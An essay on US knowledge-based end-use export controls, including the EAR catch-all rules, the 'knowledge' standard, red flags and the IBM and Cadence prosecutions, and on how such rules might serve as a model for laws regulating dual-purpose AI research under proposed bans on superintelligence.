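# Knowledge-based end-use export controls as a model for regulating dual-purpose AI research

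## Controlling an ordinary thing by its use

A knowledge-based end-use control is an export rule that requires a licence for an item, however ordinary, if the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the recipient will use the item for a prohibited purpose such as building a nuclear weapon. The United States has had such rules since the early 1980s. Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans across most cognitive tasks, face a similar problem, because much of the research that leads towards it also improves products that a ban would not cover.

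One example is a method that halves the cost of reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the language model more likely to produce whatever scored well. Researchers call each attempt a rollout or trajectory, and generating rollouts is expensive. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), each round of training has to wait for its slowest rollouts. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a further cost of training models to write software, which is that the training system has to set up a working software environment for every attempt, run commands in it and then reset it.

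Suppose a team at an AI company finds a way to halve these costs. The company's coding assistant and its next general-purpose model both get better, because the same budget now buys about twice as much practice. *RLAnything* (2026), for example, used one training system for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based test world, and models that write code. The saving may well be larger for the most ambitious models, since generation takes up a growing share of training time as a model's outputs get longer. But that is a difference of degree, and a good coding assistant needs long chains of reasoning too.

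Work like this is dual-purpose AI research because its results improve ordinary AI products and also advance the development of superintelligence. It is difficult to ban because it looks the same whatever its purpose. An inspector could read the code, the experiment logs and the finished paper without learning whether the company wanted a cheaper coding assistant or a superintelligent system. A ban on every such project would cover much of the AI industry's daily work, but if the ban exempted them all, developers could lawfully take most of the steps towards a superintelligent system, and only the last would be illegal.

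### Dual-use goods and licences

Export law has dealt with a version of this problem for decades in regulating dual-use goods. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines these as items that have civilian applications and also applications in the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The State Department controls exports of weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates exports of commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes and enforces.

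A dual-use good such as an industrial furnace can make hip joints for one buyer and bomb parts for another, but the exporter can at least ask which buyer has placed the order. In dual-purpose research, a single result may serve both purposes, and the company may have no outside buyer to ask about.

The main instrument of export control is the licence. Unlike a prohibition, a licence requirement lets the exporter apply to the government for permission, which may be granted. Nilsson (2000), then a senior export policy analyst at the Commerce Department, described the review in *"Catch All" Controls*. Commerce refers each application to other agencies, most often the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Together they consider, among other things, whether the item suits its stated use, how much it could contribute to a weapons programme, and how likely the buyer is to divert it. A prohibition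 involves no such review, although an agency that refuses every application for a certain use has in effect prohibited it. A legislature that wanted to ban superintelligence could use both instruments, prohibiting the finished system and requiring only a licence for research that might contribute to it.

### Lists and catch-alls

Regulators can decide which exports need a licence in two ways. One is a list-based control, which depends on what the item is. The US Commerce Control List describes items by technical specification, so an exporter with a data sheet can usually work out whether a product is on it. Most products are not on it, and according to Nilsson, over 95 percent of US exports were subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but on no list.

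A catch-all control applies to those unlisted items when they are going to a prohibited end use or end user. *EAR Part 744*, a set of training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, gives BIS's definition of a catch-all as a control that requires a licence for items that would not otherwise need one, given their classification and destination. The requirement applies if the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, a term that the EAR define more broadly than everyday speech does, or if BIS informs the exporter of it. Nilsson explained that the control depends on the end use or end user instead of the equipment's capabilities. He gave the example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. The computer and the bakery may both be ordinary, but the combination is a red flag, a circumstance that suggests an improper end use and that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

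A list gives exporters certainty, but it covers only what its drafters foresaw, and a buyer can often make do with something just below the specification. A catch-all covers items nobody thought to list, but exporters then have to judge their customers' intentions. Nilsson conceded that this made the rules hard to follow, and that they had at times burdened both industry and government.

A list would be a poor tool for controlling the reinforcement-learning method. The same method trains a would-be superintelligence and a coding assistant, so any technical description that covers one use also covers the other. Existing US controls give little guidance on this. Cremean found that they have concentrated on the hardware that runs AI, and that the few controls on AI software apply only to niche models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are not public. A rule that separated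 the two uses would have to depend on something other than the method, such as what its developers know about how it will be used.

### Iraq and the origin of the catch-all

The first American catch-all covered nuclear weapons. According to Nilsson, the US government realised in the 1970s that, despite having one of the broadest control systems in the world, it had no good way to keep common, unlisted items out of foreign weapons programmes. It responded in the early 1980s with a control on items intended for nuclear end uses. It later extended the catch-all to chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles because of Iraq.

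One sale illustrates the problem. Consarc, a New Jersey furnace maker, agreed to sell high-temperature furnaces to Iraq, whose officials said they would be used to make artificial limbs for victims of the Iran–Iraq War. The Los Angeles Times' *N.J. Firm Seeks Fraud Judgment Against Iraq* reports that Consarc's president, Raymond Roberts, had warned the Commerce Department that the furnaces could help to develop nuclear arms, but the department let the sale go ahead. In July 1990, shortly before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the White House stopped the shipment when the furnaces were already crated. According to JTA's *White House Fearing Intentions Blocks Sale of Furnaces to Iraq*, Roberts said officials told him the trouble was "not the nature of the equipment but the intentions of the end user".

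The law had made this harder than it needed to be. In *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, Milhollin (1990) told a House subcommittee that the United States and its allies had dropped the most sensitive of the furnaces from their control lists on 1 July, less than three weeks before the White House acted. That left the nuclear catch-all as the only ground for requiring a licence, and to use it the government had to openly accuse Iraq of planning to make nuclear weapons with the furnace. Milhollin, a law professor who directed a research project on nuclear arms control, expected such an accusation to do even more diplomatic harm if the next buyer had close ties to Washington.

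He also thought the government had been lucky. It knew about the furnaces only because Consarc had come forward. Another manufacturer that needed no licence and had no notice of Iraq's nuclear plans could have shipped the same product without telling anyone. Iraq was also buying the parts of its weapons programmes one at a time from different suppliers, hoping nobody would see how they fitted together. This is a serious weakness in any rule that depends on knowledge, including one for AI. Engineers who make rollouts cheaper may not know what other teams, in their own company or elsewhere, will build with the result.

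The government responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which it announced on 13 December 1990 and began to put into regulations the following March. The White House (1991) explicitly tied the new rules to Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons and missiles. Bush (1991), in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*, described three regulations. The first raised the number of controlled chemical weapons ingredients from 11 to 50, and the second required licences for certain equipment going to 28 destinations. The third, first published as a proposal, supplemented these list-based controls with a catch-all. An exporter would need a licence for any export if they knew, or the government had told them, that it was destined for chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The third regulation also covered Americans who knowingly helped such a project in other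 ways.

A catch-all would not have prevented everything that went wrong with Iraq, because it brings more transactions to the government's attention without improving the licensing decisions that follow. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's analysis of Commerce Department records, counted more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq, most of them dual-use, that the department had licensed between 1985 and 1990.

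The catch-all did allow a shorter list of controlled goods. Commerce processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999, and Nilsson presented the initiative as a way to offset that relaxation. Exporters could carry on ordinary trade without a licence as long as they applied for one when they knew of a weapons use. A similar clause for AI is attractive because it would leave most research alone and cover only the projects whose developers knew they were contributing to superintelligence.

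### What a person must know

The number of such projects depends on the state of mind the law requires. Four standards matter here. Under strict liability, a person is liable for an act whatever they knew or intended. Recklessness means consciously or unreasonably running a substantial risk, though the exact test depends on the statute. Knowledge means awareness that a fact exists or, in the EAR, awareness of a high probability that it does. Purpose means acting in order to bring about the forbidden result.

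These standards give very different results for the team with the cheaper training method. Strict liability would hold the team liable if anyone ever used the method to build a superintelligence, even a stranger who had read about it in a journal. A purpose standard would clear the team as long as its members could say, perhaps truthfully, that they had only wanted a better coding assistant. Recklessness and knowledge fall in between, with recklessness the wider of the two. It could cover a good deal of advanced AI research if a court accepted that the risk was substantial and that taking it was unreasonable. A knowledge standard depends more specifically on what the team was aware of when it did the work. That makes it more predictable for researchers, but it also gives them a reason to avoid learning how their work might be used.

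### Why the question has become practical

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills to ban superintelligence are now before the American and British legislatures. The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and the British one, which the government opposes, from the MP Alex Sobel. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions export controls as a way to keep other countries from building superintelligence, which is a more familiar use for them than as a model for rules on domestic research. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. A coding assistant is an ordinary product that shares its training methods with more dangerous systems, but companies now also use it to develop their next models, so even a project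 with a purely commercial aim can speed up the work that a ban is meant to stop.

Whether export law offers a usable pattern depends on details that vary from rule to rule, and three questions help to compare them. The first is what triggers the duty, which may be a technical property of the item, how someone will use it, or a letter from the government. The second is who must know what. In the furnace case, Consarc knew what its product could do, while officials in several departments knew different parts of what Iraq intended. A rule for AI would have to say whether the engineer's, the manager's or the company's knowledge counts, and whether that person must know of a definite plan to build superintelligence or only that the work brings it closer. The third is how the rule treats research. The furnace rules covered physical goods, but a company can publish a training method as a paper,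 and a rule that exempts publication may also exempt the method.

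## The US weapons end-use rule

Before an American company ships anything abroad, it has to answer the five questions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The exporter uses the first two answers to check the Commerce Control List. An item on no list is classified as EAR99, and the exporter can usually ship it without a licence, but only after working through the other three questions.

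The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions* sets out in full the ten prohibitions behind the questions. The first three depend on the control list and the destination. The other seven generally apply to every item subject to the EAR, listed or not. General Prohibition Five, the catch-all, bars anyone from knowingly exporting an item without a licence to an end use or end user that part 744 of the EAR prohibits. Part 744 now also covers military buyers, chip factories and a long list of named companies, but its core is three rules on nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons.

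### The three weapons rules

The nuclear rule has the broadest wording. *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, its current text in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a licence for any item that the exporter knows will be used, "directly or indirectly", in any of three groups of activities. The first is work on nuclear explosive devices, including "research on" them. The second is work on reactors and fuel plants that are not open to international inspectors. The third is work on the most sensitive steps of the fuel cycle, such as separating isotopes, even where inspectors have access. Exports to 22 countries, most of them close US allies, are exempt.

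The rule is meant for ordinary goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), equipment specially designed for nuclear weapons comes under the State Department or the Atomic Energy Act instead.

Because "research on" a bomb is a prohibited end use, a supplier can violate the rule long before anyone builds a bomb, and even if the research fails. But the rule controls only what the supplier sends, and other laws govern the research itself. An AI clause copied from it would cover a company that sold training software to a superintelligence project, but would need further wording to cover the project's own researchers.

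The phrase "directly or indirectly" sets no limit on the number of steps between the item and the bomb. In practice, the exporter's knowledge sets the limit, since few sellers know much about what their customers' customers do. Under an AI rule with the same phrase, one team's cheaper training method would be used indirectly if it went into a coding assistant that another team then used to build a superintelligent system. The first team's liability would depend on how much it knew about the second team's plans.

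The missile rule, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, covers items for rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in a specified group of countries. It also covers items for systems of any range, almost anywhere, that are meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that an item will go into a rocket in one of the listed countries but cannot find out the rocket's range or purpose.

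BIS later used the same technique for chip factories. Under the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, Americans need a licence to supply certain foreign-made chipmaking items to a Chinese-owned factory when they do not know whether it makes advanced chips. An AI clause could similarly require a developer to get a licence when they know that a method will go into a very large training run but cannot find out what the run is for.

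The rule for chemical and biological weapons applies to exports to every country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, it covers every stage from design to refurbishment, as well as stockpiling. BIS must refuse a licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to such weapons, and the missile rule has the same test. Neither rule explicitly mentions research, though the EAR's general definition of "development" includes design research.

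Small drafting errors can weaken rules like these. Until 2021, the missile and chemical rules covered the "use" of a weapon, which the EAR defined as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Read literally, this definition required a buyer to be doing all six before that part of the rule applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) replaced the term with a list of activities, any one of which is enough.

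General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from selling, financing, storing, transporting or servicing an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A bank or a repair technician can therefore break the rules without exporting anything. An exporter that discovers a violation after the goods have left must stop supporting them.

### What counts as knowledge

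The rule depends on the word "know", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines in part 772 of the EAR. The same definition covers "reason to know" and "reason to believe".

The rule is easy to apply when the exporter has positive knowledge, for example because the buyer writes that a pump is for an enrichment plant or the exporter's engineer sees the pump on the plant's drawings. The definition also covers positive knowledge that something is "substantially certain to occur", so a firm plan can be enough even if the plant does not exist yet.

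Most disputes are likely to concern the next phrase, "awareness of a high probability". The EAR attach no percentage to it. In its 2004 *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor*, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". It argued that this would change little, because companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable. It also proposed asking what a reasonable person in the exporter's position would have concluded. That could have mattered more, since this test can catch an exporter who failed to notice the obvious.

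Neither change is in today's definition, which still requires awareness. Its treatment of "reason to know" leaves some doubt about how much awareness, because lawyers often use that phrase for things a person should have worked out. According to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, the nuclear rule once used the words "know or have reason to know". The agency shortened this to "know" and stated that exporters' responsibilities stayed the same.

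Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a fact's "existence or future occurrence". This matters for AI because nobody has yet built a superintelligence and developers disagree about which methods will lead to one. If the law applied only to developers who were aware of a high probability that their work would *produce* superintelligence, many could truthfully say they were not. The nuclear rule avoids this problem by defining the end use as an activity, so an exporter needs to foresee only that the item will be used in research on a bomb. Similarly, an AI clause could apply to developers who foresaw that a method would be used in a project aimed at superintelligence, whatever the project's chances of success.

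The definition ends with two kinds of evidence of awareness: "conscious disregard of facts known to a person", as when a sales manager reads a worrying email and files it away, and "willful avoidance of facts", as when the manager guesses what the email contains and deletes it unread. This standard is close to recklessness but narrower, since disregard and avoidance count because they indicate that the exporter was aware of a *high* probability, not just a substantial risk.

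The wording has proved easy to reuse. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, US anti-bribery law has had the "high probability" standard since 1988 and the EAR since 1996. The eCFR's *Knowingly* shows that Commerce has put nearly the same words into its rules on semiconductor subsidies. The drafters of an AI law could also borrow the wording, along with the case law interpreting it.

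They would still have to decide whose knowledge counts. Export Law Blog, discussing a case against the company Amplifier Research, pointed out that the definition does not settle when a company, rather than one of its employees, knows something, or whether a company knows everything that each employee knows. This is a bigger problem in AI research than in sales, where suspicions usually start with the few people who deal with the customer.

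### Red flags and self-blinding

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published guidance on how a firm should behave under this standard. If nothing about an order looks abnormal, the exporter may believe what the customer tells it and has no general duty to investigate. BIS's examples of red flags include a buyer who is evasive about the end use, pays cash for something very expensive, or gives a freight company as the final destination. When there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and review all the information again. If it finds a good explanation, it may go ahead. If it remains concerned, it should either drop the sale or send everything it knows to BIS, normally as a licence application.

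The guidance states that it does not change or interpret the EAR. It still matters because knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists, and shipping despite an unexplained red flag is evidence of that awareness.

BIS tells firms not to self-blind by cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business, such as by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Such a policy would not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty. One employee's knowledge can also make the whole firm liable, so BIS expects firms to have procedures for passing suspicions to senior officials, and it may regard the lack of them as another form of self-blinding.

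The list of red flags grew from 12 entries in 2004 to 19 by May 2024 and became more technical. The last entry applies when a chip factory is asked to make a component with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. A list-based control could easily use a numerical threshold like this. Here the factory only needs to start asking questions when an order meets the threshold, so the threshold can be fairly crude without blocking legitimate orders.

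Nearly all the flags concern a customer, but a team doing research for its own employer has no customer. An AI clause would need flags that appear inside a company, which might include a request to test a method at a scale that no planned product needs, or a manager's instruction to keep a project's purpose out of its documents. The flag for such an instruction would be hard to apply, because AI companies also have good security reasons for telling staff only what they need to know.

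### Help from US persons

Unlike the rules described so far, the US-person support rule, section 744.6 of the EAR, covers what people do rather than items, which makes it the closest part of the weapons rules to a control on research work. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and American companies with their foreign branches. They need a licence to "support" nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or the military intelligence services of certain countries. The rule exempts friendly countries for some of these activities.

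Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these end uses. In 2021 BIS replaced the earlier wording, "will directly assist", with "will support", relying on the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises controls on activities that "may support" such weapons. The rule therefore covers a consultant who is aware of a high probability that the work *might* help, even if the help would be small. The size of the contribution matters later, when BIS decides whether to grant a licence. For the weapons end uses, BIS must refuse if the support would make a material contribution.

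The 2021 amendment also made explicit that the rule applies to items outside the EAR. An American living in Dubai who arranges the sale of a German pump to a foreign bomb programme needs a licence, even if the pump contains no American parts and has never been in the United States.

This breadth is tolerable for weapons because few Americans work for foreign bomb programmes, and those who do almost certainly know it. An AI law that used the phrase "may assist or benefit" would cover a very large share of machine-learning research, because almost any improvement in training might help someone to build a superintelligence, and most researchers know this.

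In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed extending the rule to foreign military and intelligence users generally, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*. The proposal would have kept the basic definition of "support" but excluded administrative services, certain work for the US government, and activities involving published or fundamental research, which BIS described as already outside the rule under its longstanding policy. It would also have exempted ordinary work by shipping lines and air carriers, but only from the new military and intelligence controls. Carriers would have remained liable for knowingly helping weapons of mass destruction programmes, as they have been since 1991.

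BIS received about 70 comments on this proposal and a companion rule, according to Tongele and colleagues. Several commenters asked BIS to apply the new controls only to organisations named on its Entity List, which would have spared people from judging for themselves who counted as a military or intelligence user. As of 13 August 2026, BIS had not adopted the proposal, and section 744.6 still had the older definition without the new exclusions.

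### Knowledge, wilfulness and strict liability

Knowledge, wilfulness and strict liability all appear in discussions of export violations, and it is easy to confuse them because they answer different questions.

Under General Prohibition Five, an exporter needs a licence only if it knows about a weapons use or has received official notice.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a violation is a crime only if it is wilful. Courts generally take this to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they could not have named the regulation. An exporter might therefore know about a customer's weapons programme and still not have committed a crime, if it did not know that the sale was illegal.

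Strict liability applies to civil penalties. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil sanctions on this basis under the export statute then in force, which required knowledge or wilfulness only for criminal penalties. Where a rule in part 744 requires a licence only from exporters who know of a weapons use, BIS must still show that knowledge to establish a violation. But the exporter cannot defend itself by saying that it did not know of the rule or made an honest mistake in applying it.

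Two settlements from 2026 show that such mistakes do little to protect a company. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, moved assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. Its compliance staff then applied an import-law test that does not appear in the EAR and wrongly concluded that the machines counted as foreign-made. The company agreed to pay about $252 million, the statutory maximum.

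The German manufacturer Bosch knew that its sensors and software would go to Huawei or Huawei's affiliates. But according to BIS, Bosch's small US export compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule that covered these items. Bosch received a civil penalty of about $36 million. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing Bosch's voluntary disclosure, cooperation and prompt corrections.

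The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce set the dollar figure in January 2025 and adjusts it for inflation. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting, which may cost a company more than the fine. A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million for each violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

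A legislature borrowing from this system could choose a different standard for each stage. For example, it could require a licence from developers who know that their work will go into a superintelligence project, fine those who fail to apply even if they misread the law, and imprison only those who break it deliberately.

### An order for pumps

Suppose a company in Ohio makes an industrial pump that isn't on any control list. A furniture maker in a country that the nuclear rule doesn't exempt orders ten for $100,000. The sales manager notices that a furniture maker has no obvious need for such a pump. The buyer has also turned down the installation and training included in the price. Both facts are on BIS's list of red flags, so the manager has to ask what the pumps are for.

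The buyer may have a good answer. It explains that it is opening a timber-treatment plant, sends the plans, and names a local contractor who confirms that it will install the pumps. The company can now ship without a licence. If the plans turn out to be forgeries and the pumps end up in a uranium enrichment plant, the company has not violated the nuclear rule, because it did not know and did not avoid finding out. Strict liability makes no difference, since the duty to get a licence never arose. Once the company learns the truth, however, it has to stop. The buyer may have committed a violation by transferring the pumps to the enrichment plant, in which case General Prohibition Ten would bar the company from servicing them.

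If the buyer gives no convincing answer, the company can drop the sale. This is lawful and probably common, but BIS may never hear about the order, and the buyer can try another supplier, much as Iraq did. BIS's 2004 proposal counted only 149 businesses that had applied the year before for licences that depended on knowledge of an end use or end user. That figure doesn't show how many others turned down a suspicious buyer.

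Alternatively, the company can apply for a licence and wait for a decision. Besides reviewing the item and its use, BIS and the other agencies will consider whether the buyer has a history of secret procurement, and they may have intelligence that the company could not have obtained. The company can ship only if they approve the application, but it can then do so under the terms of the licence even if it still has doubts.

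The company might instead ship without an answer. If the pumps reach the enrichment plant, BIS can point to the two red flags and argue that the company consciously disregarded what it knew. The maximum civil penalty for a single violation would be $374,474 on a $100,000 order, because twice the order's value is less than that fixed sum, and $10 million on a $5 million order. If the pumps do go to a timber plant, the company's liability is less clear. The definition requires only awareness of a high probability, so the company could meet it even if the pumps never reached the enrichment plant, but BIS would have little reason to bring such a case.

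BIS could attribute the salesperson's knowledge of the red flags to the company even if its managers said the salesperson never told them. It would treat an instruction not to ask customers about end uses as making matters worse. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would also have to prove that someone knew the shipment was illegal, perhaps with an email proposing to ship the pumps under a false description.

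## Proving knowledge: the IBM and Cadence prosecutions

Two red flags on a pump order would be weak evidence in a criminal case. The US government had far more evidence when it prosecuted two suppliers of general-purpose computing tools. IBM East Europe/Asia, IBM's subsidiary in Moscow, pleaded guilty in 1998 to supplying computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, agreed in 2025 to plead guilty over chip-design tools that went to a Chinese military university. IBM's offence depended on what the customer would do with the computers, while Cadence's depended largely on who the customer was.

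### Computers for Arzamas-16

According to the Justice Department's account, reprinted in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), IBM's Moscow subsidiary was negotiating in early 1995 to sell computers to the laboratory, Arzamas-16, through a Russian agent called Jet InfoSystems. The subsidiary knew that the laboratory did research involving nuclear explosives. At first IBM followed the rules, and in February 1996 it applied to the Commerce Department for a licence to sell the laboratory an RS/6000 computer. It also needed permission from Germany, where the shipment would start, and in May the German government told IBM it would refuse.

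That same month the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet InfoSystems, about a network of RS/6000 computers. It arranged for staff from Arzamas-16 to see a similar network in operation at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers and related equipment for about $1.5 million, knowing they would go to the laboratory. The computers went there by truck from the Netherlands in early October, without an export licence. Later that month the Commerce Department told IBM it would not grant the original application at that time. In November an employee of the subsidiary helped install the 16 computers at Arzamas-16, and Ofort ordered one more for about $600,000.

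The subsidiary, however, told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to Miller (1998), who covered the case for the Washington Post.

On 31 July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating the EAR and the emergency-powers statute that was then their legal basis. It admitted having reason to believe that the laboratory would use the computers, "directly or indirectly", in research on nuclear explosive devices or in their development, testing or maintenance. This is almost exactly the wording of the nuclear end-use rule, though the Justice Department cited no section number. The court imposed the maximum fine of $8.5 million, about four times the value of the goods. The Commerce Department added the maximum civil penalty of $171,000 and a suspended two-year export ban. The subsidiary agreed not to deal with nuclear or military customers during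 those two years.

The offence depended on what the subsidiary had reason to believe when it exported the computers, so prosecutors did not have to prove what the laboratory did with them. Russia later moved the 16 machines to a civilian computing centre under an agreement with the US Energy Department, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*, but this did not undo the violation.

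### Chip-design tools for a military university

Cadence sells software and hardware that engineers use to design chips and simulate their performance. The chips go into products such as consumer devices, cars and medical equipment, and into supercomputers, including those of the National University of Defense Technology, a Changsha institution led by China's Central Military Commission. On 18 February 2015 BIS added the university to the Entity List, its public list of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The university had used American components to build the TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed were supporting simulations of nuclear explosions.

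Cadence's Chinese subsidiary did business with the university, using the alias Central South CAD Center (CSCC) for it, and continued after the university was added to the Entity List. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) lists 56 sales and loans to CSCC between September 2015 and September 2020, worth about $45.3 million. Some of the items were on no control list, and the rest were in categories controlled for anti-terrorism reasons. They needed a licence because the university was on the Entity List.

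Several employees in China knew who the customer was. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) includes a statement of facts, which Cadence accepted as true, with evidence such as the following:

- On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff that sales to the university would now need licences.
- In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".
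- In January 2016 an account executive and a professor at the university agreed by email to go on doing business in CSCC's name.
- In March 2016 a regional sales director prepared a presentation for a sales meeting which noted that the US had "embargoed" the university over supercomputers believed to simulate nuclear explosions.
- Contract documents from 2017 and 2018 named the university, or its procurement centre, as a party.
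- In October 2019 a senior sales manager had a colleague recall a weekly email that linked CSCC to the People's Liberation Army and send it again without the reference.

Cadence's technicians had also installed hardware on the university's campus, which one of them described as a military site.

Managers outside China had seen warning signs too. In August 2016 the vice president for the Asia Pacific region told a colleague that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer, and he later approved two sales to it. In April 2020 a credit manager wrote that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. A vice president in finance suggested relying on CSCC's payment history instead, and the subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million of goods to it. The address on CSCC's account, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but there was a 54 Deya Road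 on the university's campus.

In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance that no prohibited user or use was involved. *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025), an analysis of the settlement by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, concluded that such a letter could not outweigh the red flags without further checks. Cadence's American compliance staff found the connection only in 2020, when a change in the rules on military customers led them to review their Chinese accounts. They ended business with CSCC that September.

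Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with CSCC. Phytium was a separate company not yet on the Entity List, and it gave a written assurance that it would not use the products for military purposes. But Cadence's deputy general counsel wrote that the two were "related with respect to all these transactions", and another employee called them "the same customer". By then Cadence had reason to know that the original exports were illegal, so transferring the software and chip designs breached General Prohibition Ten.

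The criminal charge was one count of conspiracy to violate export controls between February 2015 and April 2021. In the plea agreement, filed on 28 July 2025, Cadence accepted a fine of $72.5 million, the forfeiture of $45.3 million and three years' probation. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million and required two audits. Each agency gave credit for part of what Cadence paid the other, reducing the total to just over $140.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

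### A use and a name

The two cases depended on the element of knowledge to different degrees. IBM's subsidiary needed a licence under the nuclear end-use rule only because it had reason to believe the computers would be used for nuclear weapons work.

Under the Entity List, by contrast, a supplier needs a licence to export to a listed organisation whatever it knows, and breaking this rule is a strict-liability offence, as Hughes Hubbard pointed out. BIS relied on this for three of its 61 charges, which concerned Huawei and two other listed companies that had downloaded Cadence software because of gaps in Cadence's systems. For the 56 exports to CSCC, however, BIS chose to charge Cadence with acting with knowledge of a violation. The Justice Department had to be able to prove wilfulness to secure a criminal conviction. The sales director's presentation and the instruction about names were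 valuable evidence because they suggested that staff knew about the restriction and were trying to get around it.

The listing also spared the government from proving a long causal chain. Once the university was on the list, prosecutors had to show only that Cadence knew who was behind CSCC. Under the nuclear rule, they would have had to show that Cadence knew its tools would be used to design chips, that the chips would go into a TianHe supercomputer, and that the supercomputer would simulate nuclear explosions. There was evidence for all three steps. Emails about CSCC's work on TianHe covered the first two, and the March 2016 presentation mentioned the suspected nuclear simulations. Cadence's vice president of sales for Asia Pacific took part in the meeting where the presentation was due to be shown. But prosecutors would still have had to connect the tools Cadence supplied to the simulations.

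An AI law based purely on end use would face the same difficulty with a training method that reached a superintelligence project through a coding assistant. The engineers who developed the method might know it was used in the coding assistant but have only a vague idea of where it went next.

### What made the knowledge provable

In both cases, the customer was identifiable. IBM's subsidiary and Cadence's sales staff had met the people who would use the equipment, and employees of both companies had visited the sites where it was installed, so the intermediaries' names did little to hide who the customer was. For an in-house AI team, the nearest equivalent might be a project plan that names the other team that will use the result.

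In both cases, a government had also condemned the use or the user beforehand. Arzamas-16 was a known weapons laboratory, and Germany had refused to let IBM supply it. BIS had published its reasons for listing the Chinese university. Neither seller had to work out whether its customer was dangerous. Each got around an official decision, which made an innocent explanation much harder to believe. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit the goal in general terms, but developers would still have to judge whether a particular project was pursuing it.

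The most detailed evidence came from the companies' own records. Cadence's purchase orders alone would have shown only a customer called CSCC with addresses away from the university's campus. Emails, expense reports and technical support records connected CSCC to the university, and some of the most damaging evidence came from the attempts at concealment. AI companies also keep extensive records, such as research plans, internal messages and experiment logs. These might show why a team was developing a method even when the code did not.

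Investigators cannot always get such records. Cadence gave them material it had collected outside China, and the Department of Justice withheld full credit for cooperation partly because the company had not arranged interviews with some of its employees in China on its own initiative. Staff who expect an investigation can also write less down. Prosecutors tend to pursue the cases with the strongest evidence, so these two give little idea of how strong the evidence must be to prove knowledge.

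### What no court has decided

Neither company went to trial. Cadence gave up its right to cross-examine witnesses, to present a defence and to appeal against its conviction, even on constitutional grounds. It also promised not to contradict the statement of facts. The statement is therefore good evidence of what happened, but the government and the company negotiated its legal conclusions, and no court heard arguments against them.

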